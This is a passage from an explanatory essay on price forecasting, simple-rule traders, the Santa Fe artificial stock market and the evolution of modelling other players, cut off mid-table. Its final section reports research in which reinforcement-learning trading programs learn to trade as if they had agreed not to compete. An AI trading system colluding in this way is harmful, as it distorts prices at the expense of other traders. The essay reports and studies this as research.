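Without flight prices, Walverine would lose about 10 more points per client, or 79 per game. Its own clients' preferences mattered much less, since it had only eight of the 64 clients. In *Forecasting Market Prices in a Supply Chain Game*, a later paper from the same group, Kiekintveld, Miller and colleagues (2007) conclude that the best forecasters of 2002 used the same information but different methods.

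The comparison can't show whether knowing one's rivals helps. The ATTac forecasts that matched Walverine's came from a version trained on 2001 games, with the inputs for rivals switched off. A version trained on 2002 games did much worse, probably because of a software bug. Kiekintveld and colleagues also warn that a rival's name doesn't reliably indicate its strategy, because teams keep changing their programs during a tournament.

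### Good forecasts and good scores

The best forecasters didn't win. ATTac was using the faulty version when it was eliminated in the semifinals, and Walverine finished fifth of the eight finalists. Cheng and colleagues give the finalists' scores.

| Program | Basis of hotel forecast | Average score | Part from entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteBear | Past prices | 3,413 | 1,623 |
| SouthamptonTAC | Past prices | 3,385 | 1,464 |
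| Thalis | Past prices | 3,246 | 1,393 |
| UMBCTAC | Past prices | 3,236 | 1,327 |
| Walverine | Equilibrium | 3,210 | 1,409 |
| livingagents | Past prices | 3,181 | 1,362 |
| kavayaH | Neural networks | 3,099 | 1,460 |
| cuhk | Past prices | 3,069 | 1,452 |

WhiteBear earned 214 more points than Walverine from entertainment, which is more than its total lead of 203. The program livingagents missed two games because of a bug and would otherwise have averaged 3,393, enough for second place. Across all the forecasts Wellman and colleagues collected, accuracy explained at most 12 percent of the variation in scores.

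Accuracy matters more when programs are otherwise alike. In games between versions of Walverine, scores were 9 to 12 points lower for each extra point of forecasting loss per client, roughly as expected with eight clients. Stone and colleagues ran versions of ATTac with several forecasting methods in the same games. In the last 622 games, a version with learned forecasts scored 166 points above the average. A version that used historical averages scored 12 points below it, and one that expected every auction to close at its current price scored 199 below.

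The same experiment included EarlyBidder, a program modeled on livingagents, which had narrowly beaten ATTac in the 2001 finals. EarlyBidder also used plain historical averages, but it bid 1,001 for every room it wanted at the start and never checked prices again. It scored 117 points above the field, far better than the version that made the same forecasts and kept revising its bids.

That worked only because the other programs avoided expensive rooms, which kept prices down. When Stone and colleagues ran a game with seven copies of EarlyBidder and one ATTac, the copies bid against one another and averaged −4,880 points, while ATTac averaged 2,431. If market selection made successful programs more common, early bidders would spread at first and then eliminate the low prices they depended on.

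### Data or knowledge of the rules

ATTac, which learned from past games, and Walverine, which reasoned from clients' goals, forecast hotel prices equally accurately. ATTac needed data from games similar to the ones it would play, while Walverine needed information about how many rooms there were, what clients wanted and how the organisers drew clients' preferences.

Averages from early rounds could be badly out of date by the finals. UMBCTAC's average price for the second night in the cheaper hotel, taken from its last 100 games before the semifinals, was 133. Across the semifinals and finals, that night sold for an average of 85, and for 48 or less in half the games. Walverine's method doesn't depend on past hotel prices, so this kind of change couldn't mislead it directly. This illustrates the general argument that goal models need fewer examples.

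However, Walverine's assumption that programs compete sensibly for rooms can be more or less accurate. Cheng and colleagues compared the total value of clients' trips, minus the cost of flights, with the most that a perfect allocation of rooms and tickets could have achieved. The programs reached 67 percent of that value in the qualifying round and 89 percent in the finals, so the assumption was probably more realistic in the finals. *RoxyBot-06* (Greenwald, Lee and Naroditskiy, 2014) compared actual hotel prices in the finals from 2002 to 2006 with equilibrium prices based on the clients' real preferences. How closely they matched varied from year to year and depended heavily on which programs took part.

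Their own program, RoxyBot, adapted Walverine's method by drawing the 56 unknown clients at random many times instead of using an average client. It won in 2006, beating Walverine by 0.22 points out of about 4,032. Each forecast took roughly a tenth of a second, so the main burden of this goal model was the design work rather than the computing.

Walverine's designers didn't use this approach for entertainment tickets, which traders could buy and sell at any moment. Equilibrium theory is little help in predicting how prices move in such a market. Instead, Walverine learned by trial and error which ticket bids were profitable, without any model of the market. It needed 14,839 games to come within 50 points of a strategy its designers had written by hand.

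The equilibrium forecast also depended on the organisers telling every team how clients' preferences were drawn. Nobody publishes a similar description of the people trading an election contract, so a trader there would have to estimate their goals from data. This would make Walverine's method much less attractive.

### Forecasts that come true when everyone uses them

Walverine treated its rivals as buyers who respond to prices, although many of them were forecasting prices too. In *Self-Confirming Price Prediction for Bidding in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions*, Osepayshvili, Wellman and colleagues (2005) looked for forecasts that remain correct when every bidder relies on them. A forecast here is a probability distribution over final prices. It is self-confirming if the final prices follow that same distribution when every bidder bids for whatever looks best given the forecast.

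To find one, they revised a forecast repeatedly, as Townsend did for his firms. They started with prices of zero and simulated a million auctions each time. With five bidders competing for five time slots on a shared resource, six repetitions were enough to bring the forecast chance that a slot would sell at or below any given price within one percentage point of the simulated chance.

Some auctions have no such forecast. Suppose one bidder values two goods at 30 together and at nothing separately, while another wants just one of them and values either at 20. The first bidder can win both only if each costs at least 20, because otherwise the second would buy one. The pair would then cost at least 40, which is more than the first bidder would pay. If the second bidder takes one good, nobody wants the other, so its price should be zero. The second bidder won't pay for one good when the other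 is free, so both prices must be zero, and the first bidder would then want both. In simulations of this case, the forecasts kept cycling, and bidders who used an average of them generally lost money.

In the auction for five time slots, Osepayshvili and colleagues compared the self-confirming strategy with 52 others. When all other bidders used the self-confirming strategy, no bidder could gain by switching to any of the 52. In 15 of 16 similar settings, the best switch they found raised a bidder's profit by less than 2 percent. In the remaining setting, it raised profit by about 5 percent.

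In *Self-Confirming Price Prediction Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions*, Wellman, Sodomka and Greenwald (2012) prove a stronger result for auctions where everyone submits a single sealed bid for each good. A bidder's best strategy depends on rivals only through the probability distribution of their highest bids. Any equilibrium can therefore be described as a set of bidders who each respond as well as possible to a correct price forecast. A bidder who perfectly understood everyone's aims would do no better than one who knew only the correct price probabilities.

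The proof assumes that a bidder can learn nothing about what a good is worth to it from other people's valuations. That is reasonable for a time slot, but not for a contract that pays everyone the same amount if an event happens, because a rival's bid may be evidence about the event. To compute the table in advance, the designers also have to know how bidders' valuations are distributed and simulate their choices. So they may need a goal model to build a bidder that runs on a price model.

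A self-confirming forecast can still be wrong when rivals use a different one. For a 2005 tournament in which programs made and sold computers, Kiekintveld and colleagues' program, Deep Maize, based its forecasts on games against other teams' programs and on 45 games against copies of itself. The team hoped the games between copies would settle into something like the competitive equilibrium they expected among strong finalists, but the forecasts based on those games were not very useful.

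## Markets of simple rules: random traders and the Santa Fe stock market

Every program in the travel game forecast something, even if it only averaged past prices, but some markets work surprisingly well with traders that make no forecasts.

In the late 1980s, Shyam Sunder taught a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. His students wrote programs that traded against one another, and they asked him to enter one too. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that he and Dhananjay Gode wrote a one-line strategy. A buyer bids a random amount between zero and what the good is worth to it, and a seller asks for a random amount between its cost and 200. They ran a market with six of these buyers and six of these sellers, in which supply and demand balanced at a price of 82 to 86. Prices ended up near that range, as they had when the students traded in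 person, but the programs' prices varied more. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

Gode and Sunder published their experiment in 1993 and called the programs "zero-intelligence" traders. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that they tried five combinations of supply and demand. Human traders and random traders that could not bid at a loss both achieved about 99 percent of the possible gains from trade. Random traders that could bid at a loss achieved about 90 percent.

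A simple auction shows why random bids waste so little. Suppose a seller with no costs takes the higher of two random bids, one from a buyer who values the good at 100 and one from a buyer who values it at 50. The second buyer wins a quarter of the time, and each mistake wastes 50, so the average loss is 12.5 out of 100. If the second buyer values the good at 90, mistakes happen 45 percent of the time but waste only 10 each, for an average loss of 4.5. The average loss is the same if the second buyer's value is 10, since mistakes then waste 90 each but happen only 5 percent of the time. Even with an unlimited number of low-value buyers, the average loss can't exceed 25. Sunder gives a worst case of about 19 when sellers name prices too.

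### What the random traders leave out

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reject both of Gode and Sunder's main conclusions. They attribute the ban on losing trades to the traders, who are rational enough to refuse a loss, whereas Gode and Sunder described it as a budget constraint imposed by the market. Gjerstad and Shachat argue that no real market has information about what a good is worth to each buyer, or stops buyers from bringing more money than that. Their explanation seems right, but a trader needs to know only its own value or cost to follow the rule, so it still has no model of other traders.

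Their other objection is that prices don't really converge when traders are random. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with programs that learned from past bids and offers, much like the learners in Wang and colleagues' spoofing simulations. A simple model of other traders' behaviour was enough for those programs to keep prices about as steady as people do.

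The 99 percent figure also measures the traders' combined gains, whereas selection depends on what each trader earns. A buyer who waits for a price one standard deviation below average saves about 8.5 per unit in a market of random traders, but only 1.7 in a market of people. Random traders therefore leave more profit for anyone with a record of past prices.

Another objection came from Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten, who found that random traders imitate human markets poorly when the supply and demand curves have very different shapes. The trading rules also matter. In Gode and Sunder's market, each trade cancelled all waiting bids and offers. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates their results and finds that they depend crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about the market's rules.

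Some features of real markets seem to require very little thought from traders. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005) tested a model of random orders on London Stock Exchange data in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*. According to Ladley, the model explained 96 percent of the variation in the gap between buying and selling prices. He also describes a model by John Duffy and Utku Ünver that reproduces the bubbles seen in laboratory markets. Its traders choose prices partly at random and partly by anchoring on an earlier figure, and they become less likely to buy as time passes. So a bubble alone is not evidence that traders were trying to outguess one another.

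### Random traders in a prediction market

In *Zero-Intelligence Agents in Prediction Markets*, Othman (2008) gives each trader a fixed belief about the chance of an event. A trader who believes the chance is 70 percent either bids a random price below 70 cents or asks a random price above it. Othman treats the average belief as the event's true chance.

He worked out the distribution of prices from millions of simulated trades. Let A be the chance that a seller's random offer is at or below a price x, and B the chance that a buyer's random bid is above x. Then

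chance that a trade happens at x or below = A/(A + B).

This follows from a short argument. No trade can happen while every bid is at or below x and every offer is above it. Trades happen at the price of the earlier order, so if an offer at or below x arrives before a bid above x, the next trade must be at x or below. If a bid above x arrives first, the next trade must be above x.

When the average belief was 80 percent, the average price was 78.1 cents with closely clustered beliefs and 74.2 cents with widely spread ones. When it was 20 percent, the prices were 21.9 and 25.8 cents. Contracts on likely events were too cheap and those on unlikely events too expensive. This is the favourite-longshot bias, and it appeared even though none of the traders misjudged small chances or enjoyed gambling.

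The bias arises because beliefs that average 80 percent can fall further below that average than they can rise above it. Suppose two thirds of the traders think the probability is 90 percent and the rest think it is 60. Only a buyer from the first group and a seller from the second can trade, so every price is between 60 and 90 cents. Othman's formula gives an average price of about 74 cents.

Othman concludes that economists should stop crediting the accuracy of prediction markets to a small group of expert traders. His model supports this only weakly, because it assumes that the average belief is correct. If the average were wrong, the traders in the model would never correct it. The model also matches real prices only loosely. Othman notes that contracts costing around 25 cents on the Iowa markets almost never paid, but in his model they would pay about one time in five. Gomez-Cram's evidence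 suggests the opposite of Othman's conclusion, because it shows 3 percent of Polymarket accounts causing most of the movement of prices towards the truth.

### A market of competing forecasts

Random traders can't improve, but traders in the Santa Fe artificial stock market could discover forecasting rules for themselves. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico began building the market in the late 1980s. In *Building the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market*, LeBaron recalls that the builders wanted to put in as little as possible and rely mostly on evolution.

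*Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (Arthur, Holland and colleagues, 1996) starts from Keynes's regress. Investors who interpret the same news differently cannot deduce one another's forecasts, however clever they are. They can only guess at forecasting rules, test them and keep the ones that work.

In their market, 25 traders divide their money between a bond that pays fixed interest and a stock whose dividend varies at random. Each trader forecasts the stock's price plus dividend for the next period. As in Allen and colleagues' model, a trader demands more shares when this forecast is higher relative to today's price, and fewer when the forecast is less reliable. The market sets the price at which total demand equals the 25 shares that exist.

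Each trader has 100 forecasting rules, each with a condition and a forecast. For each of twelve yes-or-no facts about the market, the condition requires "yes", requires "no" or ignores the fact. Six facts compare the price with the dividend. Four are technical, meaning they concern price trends, such as whether the price is above its average over the last five periods. The other two never change, so they are useless for forecasting and serve as controls. The rule forecasts next period's price plus dividend by multiplying the current figure by one number and adding another. One of Arthur and colleagues' example rules applies when the price has risen for three periods and is not too high compared with the dividend. Its forecast is 96 percent of the current price plus dividend.

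In each period, a trader finds the rules whose conditions fit the market, combines the forecasts of the most accurate ones and trades on the result. When it sees the next price, it updates those rules' accuracy records. From time to time, a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, replaces poor rules with randomly altered copies of good rules or mixtures of two good rules.

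Arthur and colleagues ran the market 25 times at each of two learning speeds, with 250,000 periods in each run. When the genetic algorithm ran about once every 1,000 periods, the price soon approached the level that standard theory predicts for identical, fully rational investors. Traders held similar numbers of shares, traded little and stopped using the technical conditions.

When the genetic algorithm revised traders' rules about once every 250 periods, trading volume was roughly three times as high as when it ran less often, and small bubbles and crashes appeared. Technical conditions, which depend on past prices, became common in the rules and remained so. Arthur and colleagues suggest that such rules can support one another. If many traders have a rule that predicts a rise whenever the price is above its recent average, they all buy when that happens, which raises the price and makes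 the rule more accurate.

Shareen Joshi, Jeffrey Parker and Mark Bedau used the same market in two papers to study what traders would choose for themselves. *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading* argues that technical rules are profitable whatever the other traders do, but leave everyone worse off when everyone uses them. *Financial Markets can be at Sub-Optimal Equilibria* (2002) found a similar problem when traders choose how often to revise their rules.

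### The mutation problem

Ehrentreich (2002), in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*, traced much of the technical trading to the step that alters rules at random. He took the details from LeBaron, Arthur and Palmer (1999), in *Time series properties of an artificial stock market*, a later paper from the Santa Fe group. When that step changed a fact that a rule ignored, the rule started to use it two times in three. When it changed a fact that a rule used, the rule stopped using it two times in three. If P is the share of facts in use, the share among the altered ones afterwards is

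P/3 + 2(1 − P)/3 = (2 − P)/3.

This equals P only when P is one half. Suppose a trader's rules use 100 out of 1,000 possible conditions, and the step alters 3 percent of them. Of the 30 it alters, about 3 were in use before and 19 are in use afterwards, so the total rises to about 116 whether or not the new conditions help. Other parts of the program reduce the number again, including a small penalty for each condition a rule uses. But running the genetic algorithm four times as often also adds useless conditions four times as often, so a market with faster revision would appear to contain more technical trading.

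Ehrentreich changed the step so that it left the share of conditions roughly unchanged on average, and he added a check that removed contradictory conditions. Technical trading then did not appear at any speed. Traders ended up using no conditions and forecasting from the latest price and dividend alone. The rules could still find patterns. When Ehrentreich made the dividend rise and fall on a regular schedule, traders used some of the conditions heavily, forecast better and earned more than traders without them.

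Fast revision still made the corrected market more turbulent. In the table, excess kurtosis measures how often extreme price movements occur compared with a normal distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of zero.

| Average periods between revisions | Excess kurtosis, original | Excess kurtosis, corrected | Trading volume, original | Trading volume, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.072 | 0.004 | 0.355 | 0.244 |
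| 250 | 0.320 | 0.001 | 0.706 | 0.271 |
| 20 | – | 0.050 | – | 0.876 |
| 1 | – | 9.046 | – | 1.359 |

Heavy trading and extreme price movements can therefore occur without any lasting use of price trends.

Ehrentreich could only partly reproduce the results on what traders would choose. Traders who revised their rules faster did exploit slower ones, and those with access to technical conditions did slightly better than those without, but only until the price got close to its equilibrium level.

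Blake LeBaron, one of the market's builders, accepted in a review of Ehrentreich's later book that the original result depended on how mutation worked. But he also pointed to an experiment in the book where technical rules seemed to have smaller forecasting errors than other rules. The technical rules may have disappeared through genetic drift, which is change caused by chance in copying. If a tenth of a trader's rules use a condition that makes no difference to their success, random copying and replacement alone will eventually leave it in all of the rules or none of them, and nine times out of ten it will be none. In Ehrentreich's 2002 version, a condition type that had vanished could not come back.

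Selection between rules is weak because prices are noisy. The program estimates a rule's average squared error from roughly the last 75 times it applied, with older errors counting for less. If errors are normally distributed, that estimate is typically off by about 12 percent, so a rule that truly reduced the error by 2 percent could easily rank below a worse rule that had applied in calmer periods. A summary of Ehrentreich's book, *Agent-Based Modeling*, concludes that weak selection can't guarantee that only the fittest trading rules survive. The corrected market removes the main evidence that selection favoured technical rules, but because selection is weak, it doesn't show that those rules are worthless.

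### What the rules could represent

Even in the original market, the rules that evolved were price models. They could exploit patterns that other traders created, but no part of a rule represented a trader. Suppose ten traders buy whenever the price rises above its five-period average. A rule can exploit this pattern by forecasting a higher price then. But no rule can anticipate a change in those traders' habits, because the twelve facts include nothing about who traded, what they hold or how they forecast.

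Arthur and colleagues considered whether a cleverer trader could exploit the others by modelling their expectations. They argued that the others' combined expectations depend on current market information, so the best model of them would be a complicated function of that information, which ordinary rules could evolve to approximate.

That argument works only as far as the rules can distinguish market situations. Twelve yes-or-no facts could distinguish 4,096 situations, but two of these facts never change. The six about dividends are thresholds on a single scale, so they distinguish only seven levels. The four about price trends have 16 combinations, which leaves at most 7 × 16 = 112 situations. The other traders' next forecasts also depend on their stored rules and accuracy records, which can differ between two markets in the same situation. A trader who could inspect those records might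 predict a change of behaviour that the twelve facts don't reveal.

The market also selects rules for their accuracy rather than their profit. Traders never go broke, and their demand for shares doesn't depend on their wealth, so this isn't the kind of market selection Blume and Easley analysed. Arthur and colleagues believed that judging rules by profit would lead to similar results, but they hadn't proved it.

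Traders in the Santa Fe market could not have developed models of other traders' goals, so the absence of such models is not evidence that selection works against them. A fair test needs a population in which some traders can represent what others want.

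## When evolution favours learning what others want

*The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2016) studies a population whose members play games instead of trading. Some players learn what to do in each game from having encountered it before. Others know that their opponents have preferences and infer them from the opponents' choices.

An earlier version of the argument, *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* (Monte, Robalino and Robson, 2012), illustrates the difference with vervet monkeys. A monkey on the losing side of a fight sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, and all the monkeys scatter. It may understand that the others fear leopards, or it may once have given the call by accident during a fight and repeated it because it worked. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in the next fight, but only a monkey that understood the others' fear would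 think of using the call to clear a fruit tree.

### More games than pairs

The simplest version of the game has two moves. The first mover goes left or right, and the second mover then picks one of two outcomes on that side. Players know how much each outcome is worth to them but not to anyone else. In each round, the four outcomes are drawn at random from a growing stock, and many randomly matched pairs play the resulting game. The second mover takes the better outcome, so only the first mover has to predict what the other player will do.

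Suppose left leads to an outcome worth 10 or 1 to the first mover, and right leads to one worth 7 or 4. Left is better if the second mover prefers the outcome worth 10 to the one worth 1, and right is better otherwise. If the second mover is equally likely to prefer either, a first mover who knows nothing about those preferences will choose wrongly half the time.

A naive first mover plays a new game by a fixed rule based on its own payoffs, such as choosing the side with the higher average. It may play a game perfectly once it has seen that game before. A sophisticated first mover remembers which outcome second movers chose from each pair of outcomes, so it can play a new game well if both of the game's pairs have come up before, even in different games.

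With n outcomes there are n⁴ possible games but only n(n − 1)/2 pairs to rank. Twenty outcomes give 160,000 games and 190 pairs.

Whether this matters depends on how fast new outcomes arrive. Robalino and Robson assume that when there are k outcomes, players play about k^α games before the next one arrives, so new outcomes arrive faster when α is low. By the time there are n outcomes, players have played roughly n^(α+1)/(α + 1) games. That total grows faster than the number of pairs only if α is above 1, and faster than the number of possible games only if α is above 3. The table shows the totals at 200 outcomes, counting from the first outcome.

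| α | Games played so far | Games played per pair | Games played per possible game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 0.09 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 2.7 million | 135 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 65 billion | 3.3 million | 40 |

In the middle row, a sophisticated player has had many chances to learn every ranking, while a naive player has met almost none of the games it might face next. Robalino and Robson prove that when α is between 1 and 3, the share of first movers who are sophisticated and act correctly on what they know tends to 1 in probability, provided that the highest-earning strategies become more common. If each player has A actions instead of two, the range is 1 < α < A² − 1. Below this range, both types face mostly unfamiliar situations, and which type wins depends on what each does when it knows nothing. Above it, naive players have seen nearly every game and may do just as well.

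The proof's assumptions favour naive players. These players can master a game after encountering it once, and sophisticated players never infer that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

The contrast is greater in longer games. With three moves there are eight end points, so 20 outcomes give 25.6 billion games. The first mover has to learn two players' preferences, but these amount to only 380 pairwise rankings. Once it knows what the last player would choose after each of the middle player's possible moves, it can tell from the middle player's move which of the two results that player prefers.

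The sophisticated player's record is very close to a behaviour model. It lists what second movers chose from each pair, and a program could use it without any concept of wanting. Robalino and Robson accept this and remark that their sophisticated players could be "zombies" in the philosophers' sense, with no inner life. These players' advantage comes from splitting each game into the choices that other players face in it.

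### Being right and being smart

Sophisticated players still win if their extra reasoning slightly lowers their payoff. Suppose payoffs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the two players' preferences are unrelated. In a new game, a naive player who chooses the side with the higher average earns about 1.62, while a sophisticated player who knows the second mover's preferences earns about 1.67. New outcomes keep arriving, so naive players never close this gap, and sophisticated players win as long as the extra reasoning lowers their payoff by less than 0.05 a game. In a logical inductor, by contrast, prices adjust to each pattern until it is no longer profitable. If using memory also lowers payoffs, that might even help sophisticated players, because they store rankings of pairs instead of whole games.

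Stahl (1993), in *Evolution of Smartn Players*, had concluded nearly the opposite, that "being right is just as good as being smart". His players repeat one fixed game. Simple players always make the same move, and smart players reason about the simpler types, in levels much like those of level-k reasoning. Each type's share of the population grows with its earnings. Stahl proves that if only one move survives repeated reasoning about what rational players might do, simple players who always make that move never die out.

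In Nagel's guessing game, once everybody chooses 0, a person who picks 0 out of habit does as well as one who has worked through the reasoning. If each extra level of smartness also reduces fitness by more than the last, without limit, the highest levels die out.

Stahl foresaw the objection that people play many different games, and replied that a simple player could carry a list of the right move for each one. This works if the games are few and keep coming back. But for 160,000 games with two possible moves each, the number of different lists has more than 48,000 digits, so no population could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. Robalino and Robson add that a player must have the list before the games arrive, when nobody can know which list will turn out to be right every time.

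The two results therefore apply under different conditions. In a market where the same few situations recur, a trader who happens to follow a rule that works can last as long as one who understands why it works, and will last longer if that understanding takes any resources.

### Do people learn this way?

In *Applying “Theory of Mind”*, Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2017) tested whether people learn others' preferences like this by having 174 students play the two-move game for money. The seven possible outcomes form 21 pairs and 105 games that differ in more than layout. Each of the 87 first movers played 90 rounds with changing partners and saw their own payoffs but not their partners'. After each round, they also saw how often pairs of players across the whole room had taken each path.

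The first 15 rounds used all kinds of games. The next 15 left out games in which one side was better for the first mover whatever the second mover did. The last 60 also left out games in which the side with the higher average was the right choice. First movers chose correctly 92 percent of the time when one side was always better, and 84 percent of the time when the side with the higher average was right. In the last 60 rounds, they chose correctly only 48 percent of the time when the side with the higher average was wrong, though they improved with practice.

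Kimbrough and colleagues then estimated how much different kinds of experience raised the chance of making the best choice, in percentage points.

| Experience | Counting own partners' choices | Counting everyone's choices |
|---|---|---|
| The same game had come up before | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| New game, but past choices settled the answer | 8.9 | 2.5 |
| New game, settled only by combining past choices | 4.5 | 1.2 |

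The effect of 8.9 points is good evidence that people apply what they have learned about others' choices to new games. The effect is modest, since a perfect sophisticated player would always be right in those cases. The last row covers inferring "A over C" from "A over B" and "B over C", which requires treating the other person as having a consistent ranking and not just a list of habits. The estimate in that row is only marginally significant. None of the estimates in the right-hand column is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the students seem to have ignored the public record and learned from the people they had played.

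The students also filled in a questionnaire on autistic traits, which psychologists use as a rough measure of difficulty in reading other minds. When the answer depended on combining past choices, students with few autistic traits gained 13 points and those with many gained nothing. This fits the idea that the task requires theory of mind. But students with few traits also gained more from seeing the same game again (12 points versus 1), which requires no insight into anyone's preferences.

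### How deep should a model go?

A player who benefits from learning what others want might benefit further from learning what they think about other players. *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009), the working version of a 2012 article, studies how populations with different depths of reasoning evolve. The levels are like those of level-k reasoning, except that players at each level make the best reply to the actual mix of all lower levels.

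In a coordination game, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, players at every level above 0 make the same choice, so reasoning beyond level 1 gives no advantage. In other games, it is best to be bold against cautious players and cautious against bold ones. No single level can take over in these games, because each choice becomes less successful as more players make it.

Deeper reasoning does best in games where each player wants to stay slightly ahead of the other. In the Travellers' Dilemma, two people each claim an amount from 2 to 200. Both receive the lower of the two claims, plus 2 for the person who made it and minus 2 for the other. A level-1 player, who expects random claims, claims 196. A level-2 player, who expects a level-1 opponent, claims 195. When they meet, the level-2 player receives 197 and the level-1 player receives 193. When players can't tell one another's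 levels, the highest levels take over.

The result changes if higher levels can recognise lower ones and players of the same level can recognise each other. Mohlin assumes that two players of the same level then both claim 2, the game's only equilibrium. In a population of level-2 players, each would earn 2 a game, but a level-1 newcomer would earn 193. Level-1 players survive because level-2 players recognise them and treat them better than they treat each other. With only these two levels, the population would settle at about half level-1 players.

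Mohlin's model applies no penalty for reasoning, and any penalty would favour lower levels. The same is true of two sets of simulations that measured the benefit of reasoning at higher levels. In *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy*, Vidal and Durfee (1998) simulated programs that bought and sold information services. Buyers asked for bids, chose a seller, and discovered the quality only after paying. A 0-level buyer learned what to expect at each price, regardless of the seller. A 1-level program also learned how each of the others behaved, and a 2-level program represented how the others chose their actions, including what they expected from everyone else.

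A 0-level buyer is easy to cheat. Suppose ten sellers each charge 10, and nine of them deliver something worth 15 while the tenth delivers something worth 5. The buyer learns that paying 10 brings 14 on average and keeps buying from all ten. A buyer with a model of each seller stops buying from the tenth.

Deeper models usually helped in these simulations, but Vidal and Durfee report that the gain was sometimes barely noticeable, and that programs sometimes did better by ignoring a deeper model that was inaccurate or uninformative. The volatility of prices predicted how much a deeper model would help. The programs also started with useful knowledge that the designers had built in, such as the best bid to make once a seller knows its rivals' bids. In *Agents Learning about Agents*, Vidal and Durfee calculated how much experience each kind of model requires, but only for opponents who don't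 change, and opponents who are also learning probably will.

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, tested deeper levels of reasoning about opponents in four competitive games, including rock-paper-scissors. A zero-order program chooses the best reply to its opponent's past moves. If the opponent has played rock 50 percent of the time, paper 30 and scissors 20, the program plays paper. A first-order program also predicts how an opponent would reply to the program's own past moves. If it has played rock 40 percent of the time, paper 50 and scissors 10, the opponent should play paper, so the program plays scissors. A second-order program allows for an opponent who reasons like this too. Programs come to rely on a deeper model only after it has made correct predictions that the simpler ones missed.

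First-order and second-order programs clearly beat opponents with less depth, but a third order added little. The same pattern appeared in versions of rock-paper-scissors with five moves and in a bidding game that lasted several rounds, so the small number of moves in the original game probably doesn't explain it. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) reports similar diminishing returns among programs that trade with one another. A deeper model is useful mainly against an opponent one step behind, so reasoning three steps ahead adds little if few opponents reason two steps ahead.

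### Would a prediction market reward it?

None of these models describes a prediction market, so applying them to one is an inference. Whether it holds depends on how often traders face new situations, whether they can follow the same opponents across contracts, and how much they can see of one another's choices.

New contracts constantly replace expired ones, and Robalino and Robson note that a version of their argument works when each new outcome replaces an old one. With a fixed stock of 20 outcomes, every replacement creates 19 new pairs and 29,679 new games. In 500 games between replacements, a player could learn most of the new pairs but almost none of the new games.

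But a contract on a new event isn't necessarily a new problem for a trader. A price model that sorts contracts into 20 price bands, five levels of volume and ten topics has only 1,000 situations to learn, and many would come up every day. If those features are enough to predict profits, traders can learn what is profitable through repetition, and the market is closer to the setting of Stahl's model than to that of Robalino and Robson's.

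Preferences may also be the wrong thing to learn about most traders, since everyone already knows that nearly all of them want more money. Traders differ in their beliefs, budgets and deadlines, which the players in Robalino and Robson's model never have to discover. Some traders do want something besides profit, like the Buchanan supporters on the Iowa markets. Someone who had worked out what those supporters wanted could have predicted that they would also buy a new contract on Buchanan winning the next debate, even before it had any price history.

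The counting argument also depends on opponents being alike. In the model, all second movers share one set of preferences that never changes. If 1,000 traders each had their own ranking of 20 outcomes, a complete record would cover 190,000 pairs, more than the number of games. A record of what the crowd usually prefers would need only 190 entries, but it would forecast the crowd's behaviour, not any particular trader's.

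Traders can follow particular accounts on Polymarket, though not on Kalshi. The students in Kimbrough's experiment learned little from the choices of people they hadn't played, so human traders may neglect the records of other accounts even where they exist, although a program could read all of them.

Traders can learn much less from a price alone than players can from a move in these games, where first movers see which outcome someone took and which one they turned down. A contract might rise from 50 to 55 cents because of one enthusiastic supporter, several people with inside information, or a business insuring itself against the result. Even when others know who made a trade, they may not know why, as with the French trader who bet on Trump.

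A trader big enough to move a price, like Kyle's insider or the bluffing Alice, also has reason to mislead, and may choose trades to influence what others infer from them. Robalino and Robson's second movers gain nothing by disguising their preferences, because there are so many of them that one choice doesn't affect what first movers learn.

Competition would limit the spread of goal models even where all the other conditions held. First movers in the model don't compete with one another, so a sophisticated player earns as much when everybody is sophisticated as when it is the only one. But traders who foresee the same purchases share the profit. If a candidate's supporters regularly overpay by a total of $1,000 a month, and a model of what they want costs $100 a month to run, at most ten traders can run one without losing money. Market selection would then keep a few such models and remove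 the rest.

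## Reinforcement-learning and language-model traders

The sophisticated players in Robalino and Robson's model win by keeping a record of what others choose. Some trading programs keep no such record and still learn to trade as if they had agreed not to compete. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies programs that use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards).

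A Q-learning program has a table with one number for each order it could place in each situation. The number estimates the profit from that order now plus the profit that will follow later. After each trade, the program changes one number:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation).

In the main experiments, the speed of learning, α, is 0.01, and the weight on the future, ρ, is 0.95. Suppose the old estimate is 100, the order earns 10, and the best estimate in the next situation is 120. The program then calculates a new value of 10 + 0.95 × 120 = 124 and moves the old estimate 1% of the way toward it, to 100.24. The program usually places the order with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, and it does so less often over time.

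Two such programs trade in a version of Kyle's market. Each period, they trade a new asset whose value they both know exactly, and they also see the previous period's price and value. Each program can face 3,100 situations and choose among 15 orders in each, so its table has 46,500 entries, none of which represents the other program.

The market also includes noise traders, a market maker, and investors who ignore news and buy more whenever the price falls below the asset's long-run average. Dou and colleagues call the last group information-insensitive investors; a shorter name is "bargain hunters".

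A simplified example shows what the programs could gain by trading less. Suppose an asset is worth 24 cents more than its average price, and each contract either program buys raises the price by 1 cent.

| A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
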